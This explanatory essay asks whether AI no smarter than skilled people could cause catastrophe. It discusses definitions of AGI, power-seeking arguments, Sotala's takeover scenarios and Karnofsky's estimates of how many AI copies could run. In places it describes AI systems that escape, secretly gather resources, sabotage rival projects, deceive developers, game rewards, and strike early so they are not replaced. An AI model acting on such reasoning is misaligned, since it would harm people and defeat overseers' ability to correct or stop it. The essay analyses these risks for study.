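# Could human-level AI cause severe harm without superintelligence?

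## What counts as human-level AI, and what counts as severe harm?

Human-level AI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Researchers often call much the same idea artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they have no agreed test for when a system has reached it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity or take control of its future. That argument is about systems too capable for people to outwit or stop.

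A different worry is that AI could do great harm without being superintelligent. Software about as capable as an ordinary programmer or office worker might do so if it can use tools, work unsupervised, keep going for weeks and run as a million copies. Whether it could depends a good deal on what "human-level" and "severe harm" mean, and people who disagree are sometimes just using the words differently. For instance, people may easily slide from claiming that such AI could do serious damage to claiming that it could cause a global catastrophe, and then that it could end humanity or permanently disempower it. A costly cyberattack by an AI system would be good evidence that AI can do serious damage, but it would add little to the case that AI could cause extinction.

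### Which people, and which tasks?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects that the phrase "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities it refers to, and doesn't account for the abilities in which AI is already superhuman. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) had faced the same problem earlier, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They reviewed nine existing definitions and replaced the single threshold with a two-dimensional scale of performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard).

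| Level | Performance on a task | Example of a narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
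| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

From "Competent" upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. "Competent" is therefore a higher standard than it sounds, since the median programmer is far better at programming than the median adult. A general system counts as "Competent" if it meets that standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some of them. It must also be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but short of 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too.

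Nobody is at once a median accountant, lawyer, network engineer and microbiologist. A system that was merely "Competent" in every field would therefore have a breadth that no living person has, which matters for any argument about danger.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *A Definition of AGI* by using a single well-educated adult as the standard. They explicitly rule out the combined knowledge of all well-educated people. Different systems therefore count as human-level under the two standards, though neither standard includes physical skill.

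Here, "human-level AI" means a system that does most intellectual work about as well as an ordinary skilled adult working remotely at a computer. This is close to "Competent" on the DeepMind scale, including the breadth that level requires. The comparison to a remote worker is useful because it reminds readers that the system can reach the physical world only through a network connection or other people.

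Reliability is harder to define. Some researchers argued in 2023 that current language models were already AGI because they could discuss or attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably get it right, is general but does not perform well enough. They also warn that a system may do worse in use than in tests. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert", but think most users got only "Competent" results because they did not know how to phrase their requests. Reliability may also fall as tasks get longer, from ten minutes to a day for example, so researchers also measure time horizons, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

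### Real systems are uneven

Human mental abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can do calculus can usually also remember what happened yesterday. AI systems can have some of these abilities without the others, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to measure how uneven their abilities are. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results, and derive ten broad abilities worth ten points each. They then adapt psychologists' tests of these abilities for AI systems.

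OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics (the tests stop at calculus) and in reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. It got 7 for solving novel problems on the spot, 4 for working memory and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Newer models would need to be scored separately, so these results are better evidence of how uneven a system's abilities can be than of where AI stands now.

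The total score hides how uneven a system's abilities are. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 with nothing for memory storage, and it would then work under a kind of amnesia. Developers compensate by letting the model take in very long texts at once, such as a whole codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Their view may be right for a theory of intelligence, but it seems too strict for judging danger, which depends on whether the system can get the job done with its workarounds in place. Chess programs, for example, probably overtook the best grandmasters while still having a worse feel for the position, because their search made up for it.

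Because AI abilities are uneven, a dangerous one can also arrive before general human-level AI does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, concludes that AGI has no clear threshold and that governments should instead watch for sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. On this view, a system that cannot fold clothes could still be a national security concern. This is persuasive as advice about what to monitor, but unevenness can also make a system less dangerous. One that writes excellent attack code but loses track of its plan after an hour poses a different and perhaps smaller threat than a competent human attacker.

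### Superintelligence, and whether a crowd counts

Most definitions of superintelligence, including the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, follow Bostrom's in describing an AI system that thinks far better than people do in almost every field that matters. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises three forms he said it could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on work that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

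This creates a puzzle for anyone discussing human-level AI on its own. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the speed form as a system that can do what "a typical human mind" can do, but much faster. By that definition, an ordinary mind becomes superintelligent once it runs on fast enough hardware. If a million copies of a system that programs as well as a median programmer each worked at many times human speed, no copy could solve a problem that defeats a good programmer. But the population might still count as superintelligent, both for its speed and for its size, and a critic could fairly say that any danger from it is a danger from superintelligence.

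The strength of this point depends on how capable a collective must be to count as superintelligent. Bostrom requires it to vastly outperform any current cognitive system, including today's companies, governments and scientific fields, across many very general domains. Readers discussing the chapter under *Superintelligence 5* found this odd. One observed that humanity as a whole is plainly superintelligent compared with one person, yet doesn't qualify because the bar moves with what current systems can do. Another wondered why anything special should happen at a threshold that represents different levels of ability for different kinds of entity.

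Evidence from human groups suggests that the change from human-level to superhuman ability is more gradual than abrupt. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments in which groups mostly outperform individuals. In one from 1932, groups of four solved reasoning problems far more often than people working alone, and on the hardest problems, wrong suggestions were caught mostly by members other than the one who made them. But a 1952 study found that groups of four did no better at twenty questions than groups of two. A commenter on the same page argues that corporations are not superintelligences, because nobody can confidently dismiss an outsider's claim that a company could do ten per cent better by its own standards, whereas an ordinary player can't credibly make such a claim about a strong chess program's moves. The reply to this comment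 is that this kind of efficiency is relative, and a firm may seem inefficient compared with a market but still be formidable to a person trying to restrain it.

Because the label "human-level" is imprecise, it is better to define it by the individual system. Here it means that no individual system is qualitatively beyond skilled humans. The definition doesn't limit how many copies run or how fast they run. This distinction matters in practice because a developer who tests one copy of a model may get an accurate, reassuring result and still learn little about what a hundred thousand copies could do together.

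The dividing line is not perfectly sharp. Bostrom notes that a person could in principle solve any computable problem by working through a computer's steps by hand, very slowly, so even a difference in quality might be an extreme difference in speed. His definition therefore depends heavily on the words "in practice". They are probably good enough for the purpose, because no person will carry out a plan that would take them ten thousand years.

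### What problem-solving skill leaves out

A high score on a test of reasoning does not tell anyone what a system can do in the world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of competing AGI definitions, finds that the well-educated-adult standard leaves out autonomous agency and never states whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it. A system could in principle score 100 and do nothing except answer questions. Aguirre likewise treats autonomy as a property of its own, alongside generality and intelligence, and thinks the combination is what makes people so effective. Five other capabilities bear on how much harm a system of a given skill could do:

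- Tools are the software through which a system acts, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account.
- Autonomy is how long and how freely it acts without a person approving its steps.
- Persistence is the ability to keep pursuing a task over time, through failures and interruptions.
- Speed is how much work one running instance gets through in an hour, compared with a person.
- Copying is running the same trained model many times at once, with each copy starting from everything the model has learned.

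An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools. Whoever deploys it partly decides how much autonomy it has. Morris and colleagues stress that greater capability makes greater autonomy possible but not inevitable, and they expected fully autonomous agents to become workable only around the "Exceptional" level. But by March 2025, Aguirre reports, major companies were already putting vast resources into autonomous systems and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

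### How bad, and by what route?

"Severe harm" covers outcomes of very different sizes. Serious damage hurts many people or costs a great deal, but the world recovers from it. Examples are a long power cut across a region or an attack that kills hundreds. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written at length about AI risk below the level of superintelligence, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at ten million deaths, or roughly one in every 800 people alive. In an irreversible collapse, many people survive but can never rebuild an industrial civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over their collective future and cannot get it back, and extinction means that nobody is left.

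These outcomes do not fall on a single scale of severity. Humanity could be disempowered without a single death, while a catastrophe that killed a billion people could still leave the survivors in control of what happened next. Some outcomes may also be much harder to cause than others. Ten million deaths would be an immense disaster, but something that can kill one person in 800 may be far from able to kill everyone, including people on remote islands.

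The same harm can also happen in different ways. Suppose a region loses electricity for a month. Criminals might have told an AI agent to attack the grid, which is misuse. Or a utility might have asked an agent to test its defences, and the agent shut down equipment it had no permission to touch. This is misalignment, a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Or every utility in the region might have bought the same automated controller because it was cheaper than staff. The controllers all failed in the same heatwave, and the engineers who could have run the grid by hand had left. This is harm from ordinary deployment, where nobody attacks anything and no system strays from its instructions. It also includes slower changes, such as people losing their bargaining power as AI takes over their work.

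The precautions that could help depend on the route to harm. Refusing criminal requests would not stop the over-eager tester, and a perfectly obedient system would still carry out its owner's harmful orders. The routes can also combine in one event, for example when a criminal deploys an agent and it goes further than he wanted.

Morris and colleagues apply a similar division to their scale. Below the "Expert" level, they expect risks to come mostly from what people do with AI. At "Expert", they add job losses and economic disruption. They place many of the concerns about human extinction at "Exceptional" and above, where a system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them to reach a goal they had specified badly. If that is right, human-level AI is mainly a misuse problem. But this placement is their judgement, illustrated with a thought experiment. It also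 compares a single system with its operators, and the scale does not account for how many copies are running.

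## Which parts of the superintelligence argument need superintelligence?

Bostrom argues that AI systems with the wrong goals would try to gain power over people, and that AI would soon become capable enough to succeed. Most of what he says about motives would also apply to a system no cleverer than a skilled person, but what he says about ability would not. An argument that human-level AI is dangerous therefore needs a different reason to think such systems could succeed.

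Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical debate, treat the two claims separately. They call the claim about motives the Problem of Power-Seeking. Written as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some advanced AI systems will seek power, because resources, influence and staying switched on help with a wide range of goals.
2. Some of these systems will get it.
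3. AI systems that hold great power and compete with people for resources and influence could cause a catastrophe.
4. People will build and deploy such systems anyway.

The claim about ability is the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve very rapidly once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The philosopher David Chalmers gave it this form in 2010:

5. There will be human-level AI.
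6. If there is human-level AI, AI that surpasses most people will follow soon after.
7. If there is AI that surpasses most people, AI far above human level will follow soon after that.

Chalmers adds to each premise the condition that no disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle gets in the way. Bales and colleagues advise reading both arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible rather than very likely.

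Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI, which Bales and colleagues draw on, doesn't assume general superintelligence. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power. A system could meet these conditions and still be bad at other work, such as law. But because it must outperform the best humans at something important, his argument doesn't cover AI that is only as capable as an ordinary skilled worker. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%.

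### Bad goals don't take brilliance

The premise that AI would seek power rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. Recognizing this doesn't take superhuman intelligence, since most adults understand that money helps them get more done.

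Bostrom also needed to show that a superintelligence could have goals that people would find monstrous or pointless. His orthogonality thesis says that arbitrarily high intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and might not keep the arbitrary ones. Bales and colleagues reply that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. This reply works better for human-level AI than for superintelligence, because its evidence comes from humans. Someone who argues only that human-level AI could cause severe harm doesn't have to make any claim about what a superintelligence would want.

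Training can also produce misaligned goals in systems much less capable than people. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a reward based on how well it did, and changes to earn more reward next time. Sometimes the reward is for the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded one system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to win the race, but it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. One learned to collect shields in a world with monsters, and kept collecting them in places without monsters, where doing so made no sense.

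Even writers who are sceptical of AI doom describe much the same process. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects the idea that agents act of their own volition, and attributes recent cases of cheating to training that rewarded undetected cheating. The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply the word both to a model that follows an order to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website against its users' wishes. The complaint about loose usage is fair, but the bioweapon case is better described as misuse, and without it the word has a clear enough meaning. The premise needs only that systems reliably pursue things their developers didn't intend, whether or not that counts as volition.

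One reason for expecting AI systems to have goals is weaker at human level. According to coherence arguments, a sufficiently advanced system would act as though it maximised a single measure of value, because otherwise others could manipulate it into choices that leave it worse off. Some philosophers dispute this even for very advanced systems. The argument is less convincing for systems at the level of ordinary adults, who often fall for this sort of manipulation and get by anyway. A more practical reason applies equally at human level. Systems that pursue goals are good at complicated jobs, so developers build them on purpose. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has proposed a different design for advanced AI, argues that developers could and should do without such goals. He may be right that they could, but all developers would have to choose to do without them.

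The incentives to deploy AI also apply to human-level systems, and may even be stronger for them. Bales and colleagues point to competition between companies and between governments, and to people who don't take the danger seriously. A system that can do a competent accountant's job is already worth a lot of money, and it looks much less alarming than a superintelligence would. They also mention the counterargument that catastrophe is bad for business, which gives even greedy companies a reason to invest in safety. This counterargument is strongest for harms that a company can foresee and would have to pay for itself.

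A system's capabilities affect how much power it would find worthwhile to seek. A superintelligence that could easily take over the world would have little reason not to try. Most people would benefit from more money, but they don't rob banks, partly because bank robberies tend to go badly. If a human-level system's bid for power would likely go badly too, it might instead pursue its odd goals within the rules, or quietly take resources that nobody would miss.

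### Checking a human-level system

One standard explanation for why people would deploy dangerous AI is that it could fool them by appearing safe during development and becoming dangerous once in use. If the system were superintelligent, its developers might be unable to understand its plans even if they could read them, and after a successful takeover they would have no chance to correct their mistake.

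Human-level AI would be easier to oversee and correct than superintelligence. A skilled auditor can follow a fraud once someone points it out, and a security engineer can usually work out what a piece of malicious code does. If a human-level system misbehaves and fails, its developers will probably still be able to study what went wrong and train it differently. They could then use trial and error, which is how engineers make most technologies safe.

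The premise that people couldn't understand or correct the system is weaker for human-level AI, but it still has some force. Ordinary people deceive employers who are as clever as they are. Much of the difficulty in predicting misaligned behaviour also comes from the training method rather than the system's intelligence. Developers reward results without specifying how the system should get them, which is why a simple boat-racing program could surprise its designers. And a reviewer who could understand any single decision by a million copies would still have time to look at very few of them. The strength of the premise therefore depends on how much checking people actually do.

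### What could replace superior intellect?

In the standard argument, AI gets the upper hand because it keeps improving. Bostrom says the speed of improvement depends on optimisation power (the amount and quality of effort that goes into improving AI) and recalcitrance (how hard AI is to improve). Once AI systems supply most of the effort, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Chalmers relies on a similar assumption, the proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Bales and colleagues write it as C(t) = a × I(t), where C(t) is that capacity at time t, I(t) is the amount of intelligence available, and a is a positive constant.

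How far capability grows depends on whether this is true. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after 25 rounds the latest system is nearly eleven times as capable as the original. If the gain instead halves every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability levels off at about 21% above the starting point. Bales and colleagues also question whether the equation makes sense, because it treats intelligence as a quantity, like length. If people can tell only that one system is more intelligent than another, and not by how much, then "eleven times as capable" means nothing. They conclude that neither supporters nor critics of the singularity hypothesis have made a fully convincing case.

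Someone who worries about human-level AI doesn't need to take a side in this dispute about self-improvement, although how long AI would remain at that level matters for other reasons. A misaligned human-level system might not even want to improve itself. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system would face the same alignment problem as its developers. It may be unable to control the goals of its improved successors and may therefore see self-improvement as a risk.

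Without the singularity, though, the argument needs another explanation of how AI could win a conflict with people. The word "capable" can hide this gap. Suppose someone argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, that they will build it if they can, that some of it will be misaligned, that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and that it will succeed. This argument never mentions superintelligence, and its last step is almost true by definition if "capable" means succeeding when you try. The difficulty is all in the first step, because anyone making the argument about human-level AI has to explain what, other than superior intellect, would make the AI capable.

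Bales and colleagues mention two ways AI might gain power without superintelligence. Software is easy to copy, so capable systems that cooperated might seize power through sheer numbers. People might also hand power to the systems because they are useful, for instance if a military let AI control its drones. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* suggests looking at particular abilities instead of general intelligence.

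Sotala argues that people worry about superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have whatever abilities a takeover requires, so a system with those abilities would be just as worrying even if it were mediocre at everything else. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though he expects there are others. He thinks this also answers critics who dismiss superintelligence on the grounds that intelligence has many dimensions, since a system can be dangerous without being ahead on all of them.

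How capable an AI must be to cause severe harm depends on its surroundings. Sotala points out that the skill at biological attack an AI would need to pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself against one. The same model could therefore become more dangerous if a country let its disease surveillance lapse.

This idea doesn't fully show that human-level AI could cause severe harm, because a system might still need to be superhuman at something. To take over the world through persuasion, an AI would have to be far more persuasive than any human who has tried. The relevant cases for strictly human-level AI are those where ordinary professional skill can already do great damage, given the right access or enough people working at it.

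Sotala's clearest example is a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal, who could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. A president's power to destroy comes from the office and from the people and machines that carry out its orders, so an AI system of ordinary ability could in principle do as much damage if it held the same authority. But the example doesn't explain how an AI would get that authority. Mark Molyneux of Commvault, a data-protection company, objects in ITPro's *AI risk decoded* that an agent can't simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon, because real-world barriers stand between generating an instruction and carrying it out. He works for a vendor and doesn't analyze launch systems, but his general point seems right. The danger in the nuclear case depends on whether people would delegate that authority to AI or fail to stop AI from taking it.

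Sotala thinks people might well let AI systems loose on purpose. Owners could free a system, or put it in charge of a large company, because their competitors were doing the same or because they trusted it. They could also free it because they were terrorists or criminals, because they believed it was ethical, or because they were desperate, for example if they would otherwise soon die. A system could also be in control while still formally confined. If it only advised a company but had never been wrong, managers might not want to risk their jobs by overruling it. A human-level system probably wouldn't have a perfect record, but managers may also defer to one that is right more often than they are.

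### Acting early, with poor odds

Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A superintelligence that expected to gain one would have good reason to behave well until it did. Sotala argues that other systems may not wait that long, and that a system can be very dangerous without being able to take over the world. He defines a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where catastrophic means at least ten million deaths. A system that could kill hundreds of millions of people in a failed takeover would have such an advantage.

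Waiting is risky for an AI system if another might move first. Suppose a system estimates that it has a 5% chance of success today. In a year it would have a 30% chance if no rival had acted and its developers hadn't replaced it, but it sees only a 10% chance of that. Waiting therefore gives it a 3% chance of success, so it does better to act now, even with a 95% chance of failure. Human-level systems might often be in this position, because a more capable model would usually be on its way. Sotala suggests that a system might not aim to take over at all, but only to gain more freedom to act and to protect itself from takeover attempts by stronger AI.

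This example assumes that the system has nothing to lose. If it could get part of what it wanted by cooperating, a 5% chance of success would look much less attractive. Early attempts would also warn people about the danger, which a patient superintelligence wouldn't do. But a warning only helps if people can still act on it. Sotala notes that a catastrophe could contribute to what Bostrom and others call global turbulence, in which existing institutions struggle and countries find it harder to coordinate and plan. The next AI project to get out of control might then do even more damage.

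Sotala combines these possibilities into four example scenarios:

| Scenario | Strategic advantage | Ability at which AI stops cooperating | Source of AI's power | How AI gains autonomy | Number of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | Intelligence explosion | It escapes | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | Gradual shift in power | People release it for economic reasons | Many |
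| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Crucial capabilities | They escape | Many |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Crucial capabilities | Officially confined, but in control | One |

The classic takeover follows the standard argument. An AI system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, improves itself, escapes to the internet, secretly gathers resources and then strikes. In the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another, until AI makes all the decisions and too much depends on it for anyone to go back. In the desperate AIs scenario, prototypes of limited ability turn on people despite the poor odds, because each reasons that some rival may be more capable. They do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. In the last scenario, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI until it is too powerful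 for society to stop, while code that the AI wrote sabotages competing projects in secret.

In both scenarios with a decisive advantage, a single system outplans everyone else, which would probably take more than ordinary skill. The desperate AIs have only a major advantage and need much less skill. These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, but they fit the rest of the argument. Without superintelligence, it is still reasonable to worry about a global catastrophe, but the case for permanent disempowerment depends more on the number of AIs or on people's dependence on them. The gradual takeover shows how dependence could lead to permanent disempowerment, if people could no longer take back the decisions they had handed over.

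### Are there too many assumptions?

Sotala considers many routes partly because he accepts a common criticism of the standard story, in which a research group builds AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The criticism is that each specific detail makes the whole story less likely. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers examining environmental predictions of doom, make a broader version of this criticism. They want people to look closely at the actual pathways to catastrophe and at the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking estimates.

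The criticism relies on multiplying probabilities. Suppose an argument has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of being true if the earlier steps are true. The chance that all five are true is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With ten such steps, it is about 0.6%.

Separate routes to the same catastrophe make it more likely overall. If four independent routes each have an 8% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%.

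But routes to an AI catastrophe usually aren't independent. Suppose the four routes share three of their five steps: developers build capable enough agents, some of the agents are misaligned, and companies give them wide access. The chance of all three is 0.6³, or 21.6%. Each route's other two steps have a 36% chance of both happening, so the chance that both happen on at least one route is 1 − 0.64⁴, or about 83%. Multiplying the two figures gives 18%. Adding more routes can raise this a little, but never above 21.6%. If a critic showed that the shared steps had only a 2% chance of all happening, the total would be below 2% however many routes there were.

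So Sotala's approach works well against objections to a particular detail, such as an intelligence explosion or an escape to the internet, but poorly against doubts that AI systems will pursue unintended goals in any dangerous way. Misuse scenarios answer those doubts better because they don't require misaligned AI. Breakthrough Journal accepts that software needn't be autonomous to do terrible damage in the hands of governments or criminals. The routes also have to lead to the same outcome before anyone can combine their probabilities.

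Long chains can also make an outcome look too unlikely. If AI can do a skilled worker's job cheaply, some company will almost certainly deploy it, so this shouldn't count as another 60% step. Someone who divides a likely story into twenty steps and cautiously gives each an 80% chance will get about 1% overall, even if most steps follow almost automatically from the ones before.

Dropping superintelligence from the argument removes a doubtful step, the intelligence explosion, but it also makes AI less likely to win a conflict with humanity. Whether this strengthens the argument overall depends on the harm in question. An AI system needn't defeat humanity to cause ten million deaths, so the argument without superintelligence may well be stronger for a catastrophe of that size. It probably isn't stronger for permanent disempowerment, unless AI systems are so numerous, or people so dependent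 on them, that they could win without superintelligence.

A low probability also doesn't make a risk safe to ignore. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the rule that, in any hazardous activity, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. By that standard, even a 1% chance of ten million deaths deserves serious attention. The rule doesn't determine which precautions to take, and writers in Breakthrough Journal worry that far-fetched stories about extinction draw attention away from more plausible catastrophes. They say an AI-enabled nuclear war would be unthinkable even if humanity survived.

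## Could copies of a human-level system outnumber and outwork people?

The best-known explanation of how AI could defeat humanity without superior intellect is that it could do so by sheer numbers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to rival the human population in numbers and resources, and could then overpower it. By "defeat" he meant that people would all end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained.

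Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and then considers who would win. He doesn't argue in the post that the systems would want to do this. He compares the situation to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Someone who doubts that the copies would share a goal, or who thinks people could switch them off, can accept his arithmetic and still reject his conclusion.

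### From one training run to a workforce

Training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it. When training ends, the developer still has the hardware and can use it to run a great many copies. To estimate how many, Karnofsky took figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might need. He assumed that the first such system, the equivalent of a remote worker, arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the developer then spends another 10³⁰ operations on running copies, it gets:

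10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million years of running time. Karnofsky rounds it to 300 million copies that each run for a year. The copies would equal about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age people and outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. He regards this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

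On Karnofsky's own assumptions, the figure may be too low. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so 300 million copies that never stopped would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees. The hardware would also still be usable after another 10³⁰ operations. If training had taken 100 days, the same machines working at the same rate could run more than a billion copies at once for as long as the machines lasted. In practice they would probably run fewer, because chips tend to do less useful arithmetic per second when running a model than when training one.

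But no known training run has come close to 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶. If each copy still takes 10¹⁴ operations per second to run, that much computing could run one copy for 5 × 10¹² seconds, or about 160,000 copies for a year. This is the workforce of one large company, or one copy for every 30,000 or so people of working age. A developer could start with this many copies if human-level AI took no more computing to train than Grok 4, which is not itself a human-level system.

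The two answers differ by a factor of 2,000 because the calculation just divides one number by another. A tenfold error in either input causes a tenfold error in the result.

| Operations to train | Copy-years at 10¹³ operations a second | At 10¹⁴ | At 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| 10²⁸ | 32 million | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |

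These inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky's 10³⁰ is about ten times the central estimate in Cotra's report of the computing developers would have for a training run in 2036, and his figure for the computing needed to run each copy is about a tenth of her central estimate. He notes that her central assumptions would make the population larger, but human-level AI would then arrive later. Conversely, if human-level AI comes soon because training it takes little computing, the first population of copies will be much smaller than he supposed.

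It may not stay small for long. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace developers would get from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 10³⁰ in less than five years. But such a run may be unaffordable. At 2021 prices, very roughly a dollar for 10¹⁷ operations, it would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output. Prices have fallen since, but they would have to fall much further.

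The computing power needed to run a human-level system is harder to estimate because nobody has one to measure, but existing models allow a rough check. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses between 100 billion and 600 billion operations to generate each token (a word or piece of a word). They put human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A copy of GPT-5 generating tokens at that pace would need 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, far below Karnofsky's 100 trillion.

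However, models often need many more tokens than a person would. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. To finish such a task in an hour, it would need about 3 trillion to 170 trillion operations a second, and Karnofsky's figure is towards the top of that range. A system might well cost more to run if it could also do the parts of the job that GPT-5 couldn't.

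The cost would then probably drop. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI find that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, judging by five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. If the running cost of human-level AI fell as fast, hardware that could run 160,000 copies one year could run about 2 million the next.

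### Hardware that companies built to serve customers

The size of the training run matters most while one developer has a human-level system and runs it only on its own training machines. This might last only a few months. Companies that sell AI at scale have a lot of other hardware for running models and can rent more.

According to Denain and colleagues, OpenAI ran its models in 2025 on hardware equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than half of its total. They estimate that this hardware could do about 10²⁵ useful operations a day, so in 50 days it could do as many as Grok 4's training run required. At Karnofsky's figure for the computation each copy needs, it could run about 1.2 million copies continuously, whereas the computation used to train Grok 4 could run 160,000 copies for a year.

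Denain and colleagues instead based their estimate on token counts. They used OpenAI's hardware and the number of messages people sent to ChatGPT to estimate that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a model's token is worth as much as a token of human thought, this equals the daily output of 80 million people. A second method, based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on the software tasks, gives between 2.4 million and 24 million people. They combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

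Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the interval is so wide that the central figure deserves little weight by itself. The estimate also applies only to tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

The world has much more AI hardware in total, equivalent to more than 15 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026). If all of it ran models as OpenAI's hardware did, and each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky estimates, it could support about 36 million copies. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

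Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, given the limited supply of the fast memory these chips need, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI gives their result as 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using today's most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

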